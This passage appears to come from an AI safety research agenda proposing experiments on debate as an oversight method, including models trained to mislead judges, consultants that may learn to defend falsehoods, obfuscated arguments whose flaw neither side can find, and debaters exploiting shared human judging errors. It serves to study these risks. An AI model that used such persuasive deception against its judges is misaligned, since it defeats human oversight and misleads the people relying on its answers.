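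One skeptical commenter on Kenton and colleagues' 2024 post said that higher benchmark scores would probably not make debate research look useful to him, but that a clearer understanding of when debate fails catastrophically, and how to predict it, would. Researchers could test Elasky and colleagues' two conditions for useful debate by measuring the critic's advantage and the judge's checking in ten new pairs of models, predicting which pairs will benefit, and only then running the full comparison.

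### Debaters trained to mislead

Kenton and colleagues told their debaters to mislead the judge but did not train them to do so. In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of research priorities, UK AISI asks for many kinds of deliberately misaligned models for testing alignment methods. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have made a small start with models fine-tuned to answer wrongly. They found that debate training restored accuracy more slowly on the topics the fine-tuning had targeted.

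A larger test would use models whose misleading behaviour survives ordinary retraining, and compare how well debate and RLAIF remove it. The researchers would know the true answers but would not give them to the judge or use them in training. If debate removed the behaviour, including on topics absent from training, that would raise my confidence more than another gain in mathematics. The worst outcome would be a model with an excellent average score that wins its debates honestly on most topics but still misleads the judge on a few.

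The experiment that excites Roger most needs only one AI. Researchers would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and see whether it learns to defend answers it believes are wrong because they are easier to argue for. In a harder version, the consultant also earns a small bonus for bad answers. If it still stays honest, the truth has a real advantage in persuasion, and the consultant's honesty in the first version wasn't luck.

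I would add a debate condition with the same bonus. If both methods kept the AI honest, developers might not need an opponent. If the consultant started defending falsehoods and the debaters didn't, that would be unusually direct evidence for the 2018 proposal.

### Looking for obfuscated arguments

Experiments have not shown whether trained models will use arguments whose flaw neither side can locate, which Barnes and Christiano found hard to defeat in *Debate update*. To test this, researchers could choose flawed arguments for false claims, such as the range-by-range argument that a product of two very large primes has no smaller factors. They would withhold the factors from both debaters, so that neither could say which step was wrong, even though a quick test could show that the conclusion was false. Then they would train debaters to defend such arguments over many rounds.

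Researchers should run the search under the ordinary rules and under prover-estimator debate, which is meant to make such arguments useless. UK AISI is asking researchers to try probabilistic methods of this kind with existing language models. If false claims win under the ordinary rules but not under prover-estimator debate, the theory's prediction will have held for real models. If they win under both, that will be evidence against the main proposed solution. If the search finds nothing under either, it was probably too weak to be informative.

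UK AISI also wants to know how small changes in the inputs affect these methods. Researchers could have a model break several hundred real research questions into smaller claims and give each claim a probability, then change the probabilities slightly. The share of questions whose conclusions barely changed would suggest how often prover-estimator debate could give an answer.

### People's verdicts as the reward

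No experiment described so far has trained modern debaters on human verdicts. Buhl and colleagues propose measuring people's systematic errors through trial debates on checkable subjects, but say it is hard to know how low the error rate has to be.

A training run would give a more practical answer. People would judge several thousand debates on subjects they don't know, a model would learn to predict their verdicts, and the debaters would train against that model. At regular intervals, people who had never seen the debaters would judge new debates, while the researchers privately scored the answers.

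The most important measure is the share of correct answers that the new judges accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. If this gap stayed well above zero as the debaters became more persuasive, human judgment would look much more dependable than the present studies suggest. If it fell towards zero while the judges grew more confident, the debaters would have found weaknesses that people share. Debate might then still work with model judges, but developers could no longer rely on human verdicts to check those models.
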